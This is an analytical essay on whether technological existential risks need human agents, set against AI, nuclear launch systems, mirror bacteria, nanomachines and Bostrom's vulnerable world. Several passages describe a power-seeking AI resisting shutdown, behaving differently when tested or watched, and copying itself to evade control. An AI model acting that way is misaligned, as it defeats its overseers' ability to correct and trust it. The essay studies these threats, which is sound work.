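# Whether Existential Risks Need Human Agents, and What the Answer Means for AI

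## The claim that dangerous technologies need dangerous people

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2002, but Émile P. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, traces the idea to the end of the Second World War, when self-annihilation first became a real possibility. Until then, such risks came only from nature, for instance from asteroids. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, date the change to the first atomic bomb in 1945 and count climate change, the loss of biodiversity, biological warfare and artificial intelligence among the threats that humanity has since created for itself.

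Several of these threats seem to need a person to set them off. A nuclear warhead can sit in its silo for decades without harming anyone, and somebody has to make and release a designer virus. Many writers therefore hold that a dangerous technology destroys nothing until malicious or careless people use it. Some add that advanced AI may be an exception, because it could act by itself. Governments handle bombs and pathogens in large part by keeping them away from the wrong people. If AI is an exception, restricting who can use it would not be enough.

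### What makes a risk existential

Scholars agree that human extinction would be an existential catastrophe, but disagree about how many other outcomes would count. Bostrom's test, as Vold and Harris describe it, considers a disaster's scope (how many people it affects) and severity (how badly it affects them). An existential catastrophe is at the extreme of both, affecting all or nearly all future generations and either killing people or leaving them with permanently and drastically worse lives. A pandemic could spread across the whole planet without being an existential catastrophe if the survivors recovered.

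Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, divides existential risks into extinction risks, which end the species, and stagnation risks, which people survive in a state of irreversible deprivation, perhaps living as their Palaeolithic ancestors did. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a similarly broad definition, which covers any outcome of AI that permanently destroys or drastically curtails humanity's future potential, including extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilization and permanent human disempowerment. The number of deaths therefore cannot measure how existential an outcome is, since an AI system that permanently took all power from people would qualify even if it kept them well fed.

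Nuclear war, the usual comparison, is a less clear example of an existential risk than it seems. Vold and Harris report that experts think it fairly unlikely to cause extinction, partly because the explosions themselves would not reach everyone. If extinction did follow, it would more likely happen over some years, as land became uninhabitable and essential resources ran short.

None of these definitions mentions how the disaster begins. Torres explicitly defines an existential risk by its consequences, not its probability or cause. So these definitions can't settle whether an existential catastrophe needs a human culprit.

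Torres sorts the risks into three groups by cause. Some are natural (supervolcanoes, asteroids, gamma-ray bursts), and others are accidental by-products of industrial civilization, chiefly climate change and the loss of biodiversity. The rest come from the misuse and abuse of "dual-use" technologies, which can serve good or bad ends. For example, the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power plant or a bomb. Torres's claim about dangerous agents concerns only dual-use technologies, so it does not apply to risks such as climate change.

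### Agents, tools and the coupling between them

Torres defines an agent as any entity, whatever it is made of, that can choose its own actions, and a tool as any technology that an agent could use to achieve its ends. Carlsmith (2021) adds planning in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, where an agent is, loosely, something that pursues objectives using a model of the world, as a traveller to New York does by buying a ticket, checking when the flight leaves and getting up early to pack. Under the combined definition, an agent is anything, human or not, that chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals, and a tool is a technology that an agent uses for its ends and that makes no choices itself.

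The words "chooses nothing itself" are not in Torres's definition, but they help separate tools from agents. If a tool were simply whatever an agent could use, an AI system that plans and acts for a customer would be both a tool, because the customer uses it, and an agent, because it chooses. With the stricter wording, the system is an agent to the extent that it really does choose, however useful the customer finds it. Carlsmith counts states and companies as human agents because human beings are a central part of them, but notes that this does not necessarily make them harmless.

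Torres's thesis is that an advanced technology becomes dangerous only through a complete "agent-tool coupling". An engineered pandemic needs an engineer, and a missile launch needs someone to launch the missile. The thesis grew out of a complaint that writers on existential risk had described the weapons in detail but said almost nothing about who would use them, apart from stray mentions of "psychopaths" and "terrorists". In announcing the paper, IEET (2016), the institute whose journal published it, compared this omission to having a gun held to one's head and studying only the gun, its power and the speed of its bullets, while ignoring the man holding it, his motives and what might make him shoot.

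The argument relies heavily on a thought experiment. World X has many technologies that could each annihilate a species, but its one dominant species is peaceable, compassionate and almost never violent. World Y has only one such technology and a species of warmongers. Someone who considered both the technologies and the inhabitants would expect Y to destroy itself first, even though X would seem far more dangerous from its technologies alone. In a later magazine version, Torres also varies access to the weapons. Virtually every citizen of the peaceful world can reach its many weapons, while only a quarter of the psychopaths in the other world can reach their single one, yet the psychopaths' world is still the worse place to live.

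This shows that the number of weapons is a poor measure of danger. It is much less clear that peaceful inhabitants are enough to make a world safe. They would not destroy their world on purpose, but they might do it by mistake. Torres accepts that an error is the more likely cause of a catastrophe in X, while a deliberate act is more likely in Y.

Torres (2016), in *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology*, credits the distinction between error and terror to the astronomer Martin Rees and others. The distinction depends on what the agent intended, not on how bad the result is. A state that misreads its early-warning system and fires back at an attack that never came commits an error. So do well-meaning amateur biologists who let a lethal pathogen escape. A sect that releases the same pathogen to end the world commits terror.

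From here on, a malicious actor is a person or group that intends the catastrophe or knowingly accepts it, and a careless actor is one that causes harm through error or neglect. A vicious actor can still be careless about the catastrophe it causes. Torres imagines a rogue state that wants to subdue its rivals with nuclear missiles and has to guess how many it can fire without causing a nuclear winter, the long cooling that could follow a large nuclear war. If it guesses wrong, it has acted maliciously towards its rivals but carelessly with respect to human extinction, which it never wanted.

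Carelessness could well be a bigger problem than malice, as an example from Torres illustrates. Suppose that 500 of Earth's 10 billion people each have a button that would destroy everything. None of them wants to press it, but each has a 1 percent chance per decade of doing so by accident. If the accidents are independent, the chance that somebody presses a button within the decade is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 percent. With 50 buttons, it would be about 39 percent. Torres made up the 1 percent for the example, and no existing technology works like the button, so the figures are not predictions. They do show how quickly small individual risks add up as more people gain access to a dangerous technology, even when none of them means any harm.

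### Superintelligence in the place of the human

In an early post, Torres allowed that the rule about tools and agents might have "one or two exceptions" but did not name them. The paper that followed in August 2016 states the rule without qualification. Torres probably did not mean artificial intelligence, because the same post lists AI first among the agents that might want to kill off humanity or permanently disable civilization.

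The August paper does the same with superintelligence, meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. It lists superintelligence first among five types of agent that might deliberately cause an existential catastrophe, and the other four are human. Torres objects that the literature usually treats superintelligence as a technological risk, when it belongs with the agents. Narrow AI, which is good only at particular tasks, can remain a tool that people use, but a system with at least human-level intelligence would make its own decisions in pursuit of its own goals. Whether intelligence is the right threshold for this is a separate question. Torres thinks a superintelligence would be more likely to destroy humanity because people were in the way of its goals than because it hated them.

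In Torres's account, AI does not break the rule that a tool needs an agent, because a superintelligence would take the human's place as the agent. Like an unarmed terrorist, it would pose no direct threat until it gained the use of something like nuclear weapons or biotechnology. It might take over an automated laboratory to synthesize a pathogen, feed false signals into early-warning systems so that states fire on each other, or build a weapon that does not exist yet. The popular version of the rule, that dangerous technologies need dangerous *people*, fails only if such machines can exist. Even then, people could still play a part. Torres notes that programmers might deliberately build a hostile superintelligence, and counts them as a danger in their own right, although the machine would be the more direct cause.

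The historian Yuval Noah Harari has popularized the contrast between AI and earlier inventions. In an interview published as *Yuval Noah Harari* (Jiménez Barca, 2026), he said that a tool can be very dangerous but makes no decisions. A knife does not decide whether it is used to murder someone or make a salad, and "Nuclear energy does not decide whether to destroy a city or generate electricity." An agent does decide. Harari's example is a drone with an AI-controlled weapon, which could choose which building to crash into. The example shows clearly how AI differs from a bomb, but it involves a limited decision. Somebody presumably built, armed and launched the drone, and choosing a building is a much smaller decision than choosing to start a war. An AI system that started a catastrophe nobody had asked for would have to decide much more than the drone does.

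Carlsmith is interested in what happens after people lose control of a technology. A plane crash or a nuclear meltdown may do terrible damage, but the damage is passive. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, yet it is not *trying* to spread or to escape the cleaners. A capable AI system with the wrong objectives might be. Since power is useful for nearly any goal, such a system would have a reason to acquire and keep it, and to resist correction by people who wanted to switch it off. This worry differs from Harari's, which is about who decides to do harm.

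### The argument in five premises

Writers seldom set out the whole line of thought at once. It runs roughly like this:

1. Technologies other than advanced AI are inert without people. Missiles do not launch themselves and pathogens do not engineer themselves, so this looks close to common sense.
2. Their danger therefore depends on how many malicious or careless people can use them. Torres's two worlds make the case for malice, and the 500 buttons make it for carelessness.
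3. Advanced AI could choose and carry out harmful actions itself. Carlsmith expects that people will at some point be able to build non-human agents that plan, learn and communicate as well as humans or better, unless a catastrophe or a deliberate choice prevents it.
4. Limiting bad actors may therefore suffice for other technologies, but not for AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) puts the reason compactly: in misuse, where someone deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, the adversary is the user, while in misalignment, where the system pursues aims that its makers did not intend, the adversary is the AI, and no vetting of users will remove it.
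5. AI safety effort should therefore go first to the machine. Vold and Harris regard the problem of controlling an AI system as new to this technology, whereas arms races and weaponization have parallels in technologies such as nuclear weapons, and someone might reasonably want to spend scarce effort on the problem that no older field has worked on.

Most of the writers who supply these premises do not draw the conclusion. Vold and Harris give the control problem the most space because it is new, but they call arms races and weaponization equally important. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* presents a strategy that covers both misuse and misalignment. Torres went further and warned against a "hardware bias", in which scholars focus on superintelligent machines and neglect the people who could also cause a catastrophe. Even if the dangers differ in kind, deciding which should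 take priority requires some estimate of how likely each one is and how much an extra hour of work would reduce it, and the five premises contain no such estimate.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes structural risk as harm that arises from the incentives and interactions of many people, organizations or AI systems, and that changing any one person's behaviour or any one system's alignment would not have prevented. Such harm can occur without anyone being malicious or careless, so the trouble need not lie either with particular people or with the machine.

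## What it means for a risk to be self-propelled

The first premise is that technologies other than advanced AI are inert without people. This seems true of a missile in its silo, but less true of a virus that has escaped from a laboratory, which can reach the next city without anyone doing anything more. "Inert without people" combines three questions: who starts the harm, whether it spreads without further human action, and whether it adapts to efforts to stop it. A risk can be self-propelled in one of these senses but not the others.

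### Starting, spreading and adapting

A risk is *self-starting* if the harm can begin without any person setting it off, on purpose or by mistake. Building a technology and putting it into ordinary use does not count as setting off the harm. If it did, nothing people make could be self-starting, and the first premise would be true by definition.

A harm is *self-spreading* if, once it has begun, it grows or reaches new victims without anyone trying to extend it. People may still spread it through ordinary activities. An influenza epidemic, for example, can grow as infected people commute to work, whether or not they want to infect anyone.

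A harm is *adaptive* if it changes in response to efforts to stop it, making those efforts less effective. This can happen without an agent through selection, when a countermeasure destroys most variants of something and the survivors multiply. It can also happen through planning, which requires an agent that predicts what its opponents will do and acts accordingly.

Discussions of runaway technology often confuse agency with self-replication or automation. Something self-replicates if it makes copies of itself from the material around it. A process is automated if it runs without a person, following a rule that somebody fixed beforehand. Carlsmith sets a higher bar for agency. The system must do something close enough to choosing actions from a model of cause and effect that people can predict its behaviour by assuming it chooses this way. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, meets this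 bar because it plans its moves. A thermostat and a forest fire do not, even though a fire produces the same sort of outcome quite reliably.

These properties often occur separately. A landmine is automated but does not replicate or plan. A bacterium replicates without planning, as does a computer worm, which copies itself automatically onto other people's machines. AlphaGo plans but does not spread beyond the computers its operators run it on.

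### A launch system that might need nobody

A nuclear arsenal is the best example in support of the first premise. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) describes Russia's launch procedure. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each have a "nuclear briefcase", and the missile forces need a code from at least two of the three before they may fire. A false alarm could mislead these people, but a launch would still require them to act. Widening a nuclear war would also take further orders. Some of the harm is self-spreading, however, because fallout drifts with the wind and smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for years, whatever the survivors decided.

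The Soviet Union considered removing the last human decision from nuclear retaliation. Its planners feared that an American first strike would kill the leadership before anyone could order a response, so engineers designed a system to retaliate anyway, officially named Perimeter and nicknamed the Dead Hand. Former Soviet officials disagree about how far the system removed human control.

*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) collects interviews with Cold War planners, including Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces. In December 1992 Korobushin said that the automatic launch system existed and that a combination of light, radioactivity and a blast wave would trigger it. Command rockets would then transmit launch codes to all the remaining missiles, so nobody would need to push a button. Asked whether an earthquake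 might set it off, he answered that the system was switched off and was for use only in a crisis.

Nine months later Viktor Surikov, who said he and his subordinates had designed the system, gave Hines and colleagues a different account. He said that two of his superiors had approved the design, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev rejected it and the automatic trigger "was never realized". He also said Akhromeev had acted on the advice of Korobushin, the general who had described the system as real.

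Other accounts suggest something in between. Valery Yarynich, one of Perimeter's developers, said that a high official would first have to switch the system on. It would then check its sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it found them, it would test whether its communication links to the general staff still worked. If they did, and no further signs of attack followed for perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, it would shut down, since somebody was presumably still alive to give orders. If the links were dead, it would pass launch authority to the officers on duty in a deep bunker, who would make the final decision. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. As Ryabikhin notes, its real characteristics are unknown, and reports that it uses artificial intelligence are unconfirmed.

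In Yarynich's version, the Dead Hand does not start itself. People turn it on, an enemy attacks, and officers launch the missiles. Even Korobushin's version is automated rather than agentic, since the machine would follow a rule its designers had written. But if somebody had switched on the fully automatic version in a crisis and the sensors had misread a natural event as an attack, the missiles would have flown without anyone deciding, then or earlier, to start a war that day. Governments have chosen to keep people in the launch procedure, which is why missiles do not launch themselves. They could choose differently, so this part of the first premise depends on a design decision and not on the nature of missiles.

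### What happens after a germ gets out

Pathogens fit the premise much less well. Somebody has to engineer a pathogen, and somebody usually has to release it or let it escape, although containment can also fail without an obvious mistake. After that, its spread depends largely on R, the average number of further infections each infection causes. If R is 2, the tenth round of transmission from a single case produces about a thousand new cases. If R is below 1, the chain dies out after 1/(1 − R) infections on average, which is 2 when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the outbreak grows until people lower R with vaccines and quarantine, or until it runs short of people to infect.

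A pathogen also adapts. Its copies differ slightly, and a drug or vaccine favours any variant it does not stop. Antibiotic resistance spreads this way.

Mirror bacteria would test the premise further. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. No such cell is known to exist, but chemists have made mirror versions of DNA and proteins, including some enzymes.

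Immune cells use receptors to recognize many invaders by the shapes of their molecules, and enzymes to cut foreign proteins into fragments that alert other cells. Mirror molecules would often fit neither the receptors nor the enzymes. The viruses that normally kill bacteria would probably fail against mirror bacteria too, because they depend on molecules of the usual handedness. A mirror bacterium that could live on nutrients without any handedness might therefore multiply in people, animals, plants and soil with few natural enemies.

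In December 2024, Adamala and 37 other scientists published a warning about mirror life, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, in *Science*. Some of them had spent years working towards the technology. Two of them estimated in Think Global Health that the first mirror bacterium could be possible in 10 to 30 years. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* puts the cost at about half a billion dollars, which currently rules out most lone fanatics. According to the longer technical report, quoted in The Debrief, the first such bacterium would probably be fragile, but standard genetic techniques could readily make it more robust.

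All this is a prediction. *Biological risk from the mirror world* points out that nobody has ever studied a mirror cell, so the threat could turn out to be much smaller, or even nonexistent. There is experimental evidence that mirror proteins do not reliably trigger certain immune responses, but a protein in a test tube is very different from a bacterium in an animal. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported one scientist's criticism that the warning included too little about the immune system's capacity to respond and the many existing drugs that might help. This criticism concerns how fast the bacteria would spread and how much harm they would do, not who would have to start the process.

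Since the warning, scientific bodies have mostly urged restraint. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that a statement from the 2025 Spirit of Asilomar conference on biotechnology opposed creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. UK Research and Innovation, a public research funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The US National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a workshop on the subject. Meanwhile, according to Science Focus, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to make mirror life was growing and that further progress could widen the range of people who might attempt it.

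These proposals would restrain well-meaning scientists as much as terrorists because, if the prediction is right, the bacteria would spread regardless of why somebody had made them. Ruslan Medzhitov, a co-author of the warning, told AAI that he feared the bacteria might get out of control unintentionally. Such a harm can be stopped dependably only before it starts.

### Chain reactions in air and in matter

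Physicists have twice seriously considered whether an experiment might set off a runaway process in ordinary matter. In both cases, nobody would have wanted the disaster, and no living thing would have spread it.

The earlier fear was about the atomic bomb. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy if they collide hard enough to fuse. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether a bomb might heat the air enough to start this fusion. If it did, the energy released could make the neighbouring air fuse too, and the reaction could spread until the whole atmosphere had burned.

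Like an epidemic, this chain has a threshold. The burning continues only if fusion heats the air faster than the air loses heat. Very hot gas loses energy quickly because its electrons radiate as they fly past nuclei, and much of that radiation escapes the hot region before it can warm anything nearby. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller calculated in 1946 that these losses would exceed the gains at any temperature, even on assumptions that favoured ignition. Governments have since exploded more than 500 nuclear devices in the atmosphere without igniting it. The people who approved the first test, in July 1945, relied on earlier, rougher calculations and had to judge what chance of disaster was acceptable.

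The second fear concerned particle colliders, in particular one that opened in 2000 at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, "up" and "down". Some physicists have suggested that matter which also contains a third kind, the "strange" quark, might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A small lump of this matter is called a strangelet. If a collision produced a stable, negatively charged strangelet, the strangelet would attract positively charged nuclei, absorb them, turn them into more strange matter and release energy. In the worst case, this process would continue until the Earth was a hot, dense ball a few hundred metres across.

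Whether a strangelet would keep growing depends on the sign of its charge. A positively charged one would repel nuclei, as nuclei repel each other, and would stop growing. Theory favours a positive charge, and physicists also thought that collisions at such high energies were far too hot for a strangelet to form and survive. The Moon provides separate evidence, because it has no atmosphere to protect it and fast heavy nuclei from space have struck its surface for more than four billion years without turning it into strange matter. The collider also ran for decades with no sign of trouble.

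Both processes turned out to be physically implausible, so they add little to a list of real dangers. They are still useful for testing the premise that technologies need people, because that premise is supposed to follow from what technologies are. A fire in the atmosphere would have needed only one human act, a test whose organizers expected a different result.

### How the fear of nanomachines changed

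The engineer K. Eric Drexler described a different kind of runaway technology in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If each machine took a thousand seconds to copy itself, one machine would become more than 68 billion in ten hours (36 doublings). In under two days the machines would outweigh the Earth, unless they ran out of raw material long before then.

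*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, reproduces a passage in which Drexler imagined artificial "bacteria" that could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. Others called this result "grey goo". Drexler worried that somebody might build a replicator for a useful purpose and fail to contain it. "We cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers", he wrote.

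By 2004 Drexler had come to think that useful nanotechnology did not need such machines at all. He and Chris Phoenix argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that a factory of fixed molecular machinery would do the work better. The factory could make another factory, but its parts would not move about, feed on natural materials or mutate. Grey goo, by contrast, would need five abilities in one tiny package, according to a Center for Responsible Nanotechnology analysis cited in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*: moving through the environment, protecting itself with a shell, carrying its own blueprints and control system, breaking down whatever it found into raw material, and building copies of itself from that material. An engineer would be very unlikely to combine all five by accident.

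Phoenix and Drexler thought that somebody could build a runaway replicator, though with great difficulty and little reason to, and they wanted governments to prohibit it. They were more concerned about deliberate abuse. Molecular factories could make powerful weapons that did not replicate. Because these would be easier to build than runaway replicators and would attract more investment, Phoenix and Drexler treated the danger mainly as one of military competition and arms control. In a newspaper article that year, *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that talk of goo had drawn attention away from strategic competition.

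In 1986 Drexler thought a careless builder could start the harm, but by 2004 he thought the likely culprit was someone who wanted a weapon. The arithmetic of doubling still applied, so a replicator that somebody built and released could spread without further help. It could adapt only if its design let errors in copying its blueprint pass to the next generation.

### The cases side by side

An asteroid is the clearest example of a risk that nobody starts. The dust and smoke from a large impact could darken the sky and ruin harvests far from the crater, so some of the harm spreads, though nothing replicates. An asteroid also does not adapt to attempts to deflect it. When the American space agency NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos in 2022, the impact shortened the asteroid's orbital period by about half an hour.

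| Case | Who or what starts the harm? | Does it spread without further human action? | Does it adapt to efforts to stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arsenal | People with authority to launch, perhaps after a false alarm | The war does not, but fallout and cooling do | No |
| Dead Hand | An attacker and the people who switch the system on; possibly a sensor error | In the fully automatic version, until the missiles run out | No, it follows a fixed rule |
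| Engineered pathogen | Whoever releases it or lets it escape; possibly a containment fault | Yes, if R is above 1 | Yes, by selection |
| Mirror bacteria | Whoever makes them and then releases or loses them | Probably, if the 2024 warning is right | Yes, by selection |
| Ignition of the atmosphere | People who test a bomb | It would, but the physics rules it out | No |
| Strangelet accident | People who run a collider | Only if the strangelet is stable and negatively charged | No |
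| Self-replicating nanomachines | Whoever builds and releases them | Yes, if they can feed on their surroundings | Only if copying errors pass to later generations |
| Asteroid | Nobody | Partly, through dust, smoke and cooling | No |
| Goal-directed AI | Possibly the AI system itself | Yes, if it can copy itself or gain resources | Yes, by planning |

The premise holds up best on who starts the harm. Every case except the asteroid, which is not a technology, and the AI system begins with something people do, though sensor errors and failed containment leave some doubt. The premise does badly on spreading, because pathogens, mirror bacteria, nanomachines and the after-effects of a nuclear war would all carry on by themselves. At most, then, technologies other than AI need people to *start* the harm, which is a much weaker claim than that they are inert tools. A government that keeps a warhead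 away from a terrorist today can still do so tomorrow, but if it fails once with a contagious pathogen, it may not get a second chance.

### Evolution does not plan

AI is still distinctive in the way it might adapt. Carlsmith writes that nuclear contamination "isn't *trying* to not get cleaned up, or *trying* to spread". An AI system that sought power would be trying to do both, perhaps with more intelligence than the people trying to contain it.

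Radioactive contamination is easy to distinguish from AI because it neither replicates nor evolves. Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that pathogens, computer viruses and grey goo are closer to AI, but says that they too lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts the difference more broadly, saying that other technologies do not actively try to resist people's attempts to limit their effects. This is true if "try" implies a plan, but a threat can resist control without one, as drug-resistant tuberculosis does.

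Natural selection has no foresight, so it cannot prepare bacteria for drugs they have not met. Doctors exploit this by giving several drugs at once. Suppose that one bacterium in a million resists each of three drugs, and that the three kinds of resistance are independent. If doctors give the drugs one at a time, some bacteria survive each drug and multiply before the next one arrives. If doctors give them together, only about one bacterium in 10¹⁸ can survive, so there are likely to be no survivors. Smallpox had killed people for centuries, but the virus could not hide cases from health workers or wait for them to leave. They wiped it out by the end of the 1970s, in large part by finding each case and vaccinating the people around it.

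An AI system that can plan could act well while people are watching, or copy itself to another computer before anyone thinks of switching it off. A defence that has worked many times might fail because the system has learned how it works.

Carlsmith requires "strategic awareness" in addition to planning. Roughly, the system must be able to work out, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it must use the answers in its plans. AlphaGo plans, but it models only the Go board, so it cannot foresee that its operators might unplug it. A system that writes out a plan on request does not meet the standard unless it does so to serve an objective of its own.

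AI systems can also adapt in a way that looks more like evolution. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2020) in which simulated agents played hide-and-seek. The hiders learned to lock movable blocks into barriers, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over them. The agents learned these tactics over a very large number of training rounds that rewarded whatever worked, which can explain the tactics without assuming that any agent foresaw its opponents' next move. The experiment shows that training can produce effective countermeasures, but it does not by itself show that the agents planned them.

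The difference between selection and planning affects which defences are likely to hold. People can test a drug on a sample of a pathogen and expect the rest of the outbreak to respond in much the same way until it evolves, but an AI system that knew it was being tested might behave differently during the test. The difference doesn't determine which danger is larger. A mirror bacterium cannot plan but could in principle ruin much of the biosphere, while a planning AI system with little access to the outside world might achieve nothing.

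## How many malicious people a catastrophe needs

If technologies other than AI need somebody to start the harm, the number of people willing and able to start it should matter a great deal. The argument's second premise relies on this, and it suggests that the world is fairly safe while the number of such people stays below some threshold. The number of attackers needed to bring down civilization could range from one to hundreds, depending on the weapon.

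### If nuclear bombs had been easy to make

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb from it turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines that physics had turned out differently, and that anybody could cause a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

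Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why. A government could have banned nuclear physics, but some of the physicists it put out of work would have worked out the reason for the ban. The government could also have confiscated glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some first. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who merely wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

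Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no institution reliably solves global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. A few actors, whom he calls the *apocalyptic residual*, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false.

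Nuclear bombs that were easy to make would be what he calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. People could recover from that, so a Type-1 vulnerability is not necessarily an existential risk.

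"Apocalyptic" also fits some of these people badly. An extortionist who blows up a city probably does not want civilization to end. If a catastrophe takes hundreds of separate attacks, none of the attackers has to intend or even foresee it, but if one attack is enough, the attacker must want the whole result, accept it or badly misjudge it. So as each attack becomes more destructive, a catastrophe needs fewer attackers, but fewer people have a motive to carry out such an attack.

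### From hundreds of attackers to one

Even if bombs were easy to make, one person could hardly build hundreds of them and carry them to hundreds of cities without getting caught. The world in the thought experiment is vulnerable because, among billions of people, hundreds would probably each destroy at least one city.

Bostrom changes the scenario in two steps. In the first, a team of five semi-skilled people needs a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Most cities would probably survive. In the second, the same team needs a year to produce a biological agent that would kill billions after release at a single place. He thinks civilization would then probably last only a few years. The two projects are equally difficult and differ only in how much damage one success does.

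Simple division shows how fast the required number falls. With 8 billion people alive, 15 percent is 1.2 billion.

| Deaths from each attack | Attacks needed to kill 15 percent of humanity | Attacks needed to kill everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,200 | 8,000 |
| 10 million | 120 | 800 |
| 100 million | 12 | 80 |
| 1 billion | 2 | 8 |
| 8 billion | 1 | 1 |

Except in the bottom row, the right-hand column makes an attacker's task look easier than it would be, because the survivors of the first attacks would be scattered and harder to reach. The middle column may make it look harder than it would be, because famine and disorder could kill many people whom the attacks missed.

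Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be willing to mount such an attack whatever the punishment. That would be at least 8,000 people worldwide, which is more than any number in the middle column. But they matter only if they can get and use the weapon. If only 10,000 people had the necessary skills, and they were as likely to be willing as anyone else, the chance that even one of them was willing would be about 1 percent.

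### Sotos's two numbers

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2018) combines both in one equation. Sotos, a physician with the California National Guard, wanted to estimate how long civilizations like ours last, partly to explain why astronomers have found no others. His model covers the bottom row of the table, where a single act ends civilization.

Let E be the number of actors who could end civilization, and P the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. One actor refrains for a year with probability 1 − P. If the actors behave independently, all of them refrain for a year with probability (1 − P)ᴱ. The chance that civilization is still there after y years is therefore

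C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey).

This extends the arithmetic of Torres's 500 doomsday buttons over time. Setting C(y) to one half and taking logarithms gives the median survival time, y = ln 0.5 / (E ln(1 − P)). When P is small, ln(1 − P) is almost exactly −P, so the median is ln 2/(EP), or about 0.7/(EP) years. It depends only on the product of E and P, so having ten times as many capable people shortens it as much as making each person ten times as likely to act.

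To estimate E, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for work on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.56 million author names, of which 179,765 appeared on at least five papers. These people might be able to exploit a genetic technique destructive enough to end civilization, if somebody discovered one in the future. Sotos puts today's E at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia.

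There is no comparable count for P. An earlier model by Cooper used a yearly chance of one in ten million. With an E of 180,000, that makes EP about 0.018 and the median survival time about 39 years. Other values of P give very different results.

| Yearly chance that each person acts (P) | Median survival | Chance that civilization ends within a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 4 years | Almost 100 percent |
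| 1 in 10 million | 39 years | 83 percent |
| 1 in 100 million | 390 years | 16 percent |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3,900 years | 2 percent |

Nobody can tell by intuition whether one geneticist in ten million or one in a billion would do such a thing each year, but civilization probably ends this century at the first rate and probably lasts more than 3,000 years at the second. The table also shows that the larger E is, the lower each actor's yearly chance must be for civilization to survive equally long. For a median survival time of a thousand years, that chance can be no more than about 1 in 2,900 with two capable actors, and 1 in 260 million with 180,000.

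In Cooper's own model, humanity takes thousands of years to go extinct, but civilization would collapse almost at once. As Sotos describes it, Cooper gave each of 10 billion people a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of releasing an agent that would kill about half of everyone alive, and let the population grow by 2 percent a year. On average, the population took 8,000 years to fall below 4,000, which Cooper counted as extinction. But with those odds, 10 billion people would release about a thousand such agents in the first year, enough to bring about the collapse. The survivors could presumably last for millennia because so few potential attackers would be left among them.

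### Testing the assumptions

The model assumes that anyone counted in E who tries to end civilization succeeds. Sotos says E should include only people with the "full stack", meaning they can both make the weapon and deliver it on a sufficient scale. Publishing five papers on genetic techniques is poor evidence that someone has the full stack. If only one in a hundred of the authors he counted had it, and only one attempt in ten worked, the median would rise from 39 years to about 39,000. P also covers every reason someone might set off the weapon, including ineptitude and bad design as well as malice.

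Assuming that people act independently is less harmful than it seems. If all 180,000 people followed one leader and attacked only on that leader's orders, each person's yearly chance of attacking could still be one in ten million, but the chance of any attack by the group would also be one in ten million, instead of about 1 in 56. When one attack is enough for a catastrophe, linking people's actions in this way lowers the risk. Links between attackers can raise the risk with easy bombs, where a catastrophe needs many attackers. Bostrom notes that after the first explosion everyone would have the idea in mind, and imitators could carry out the other attacks.

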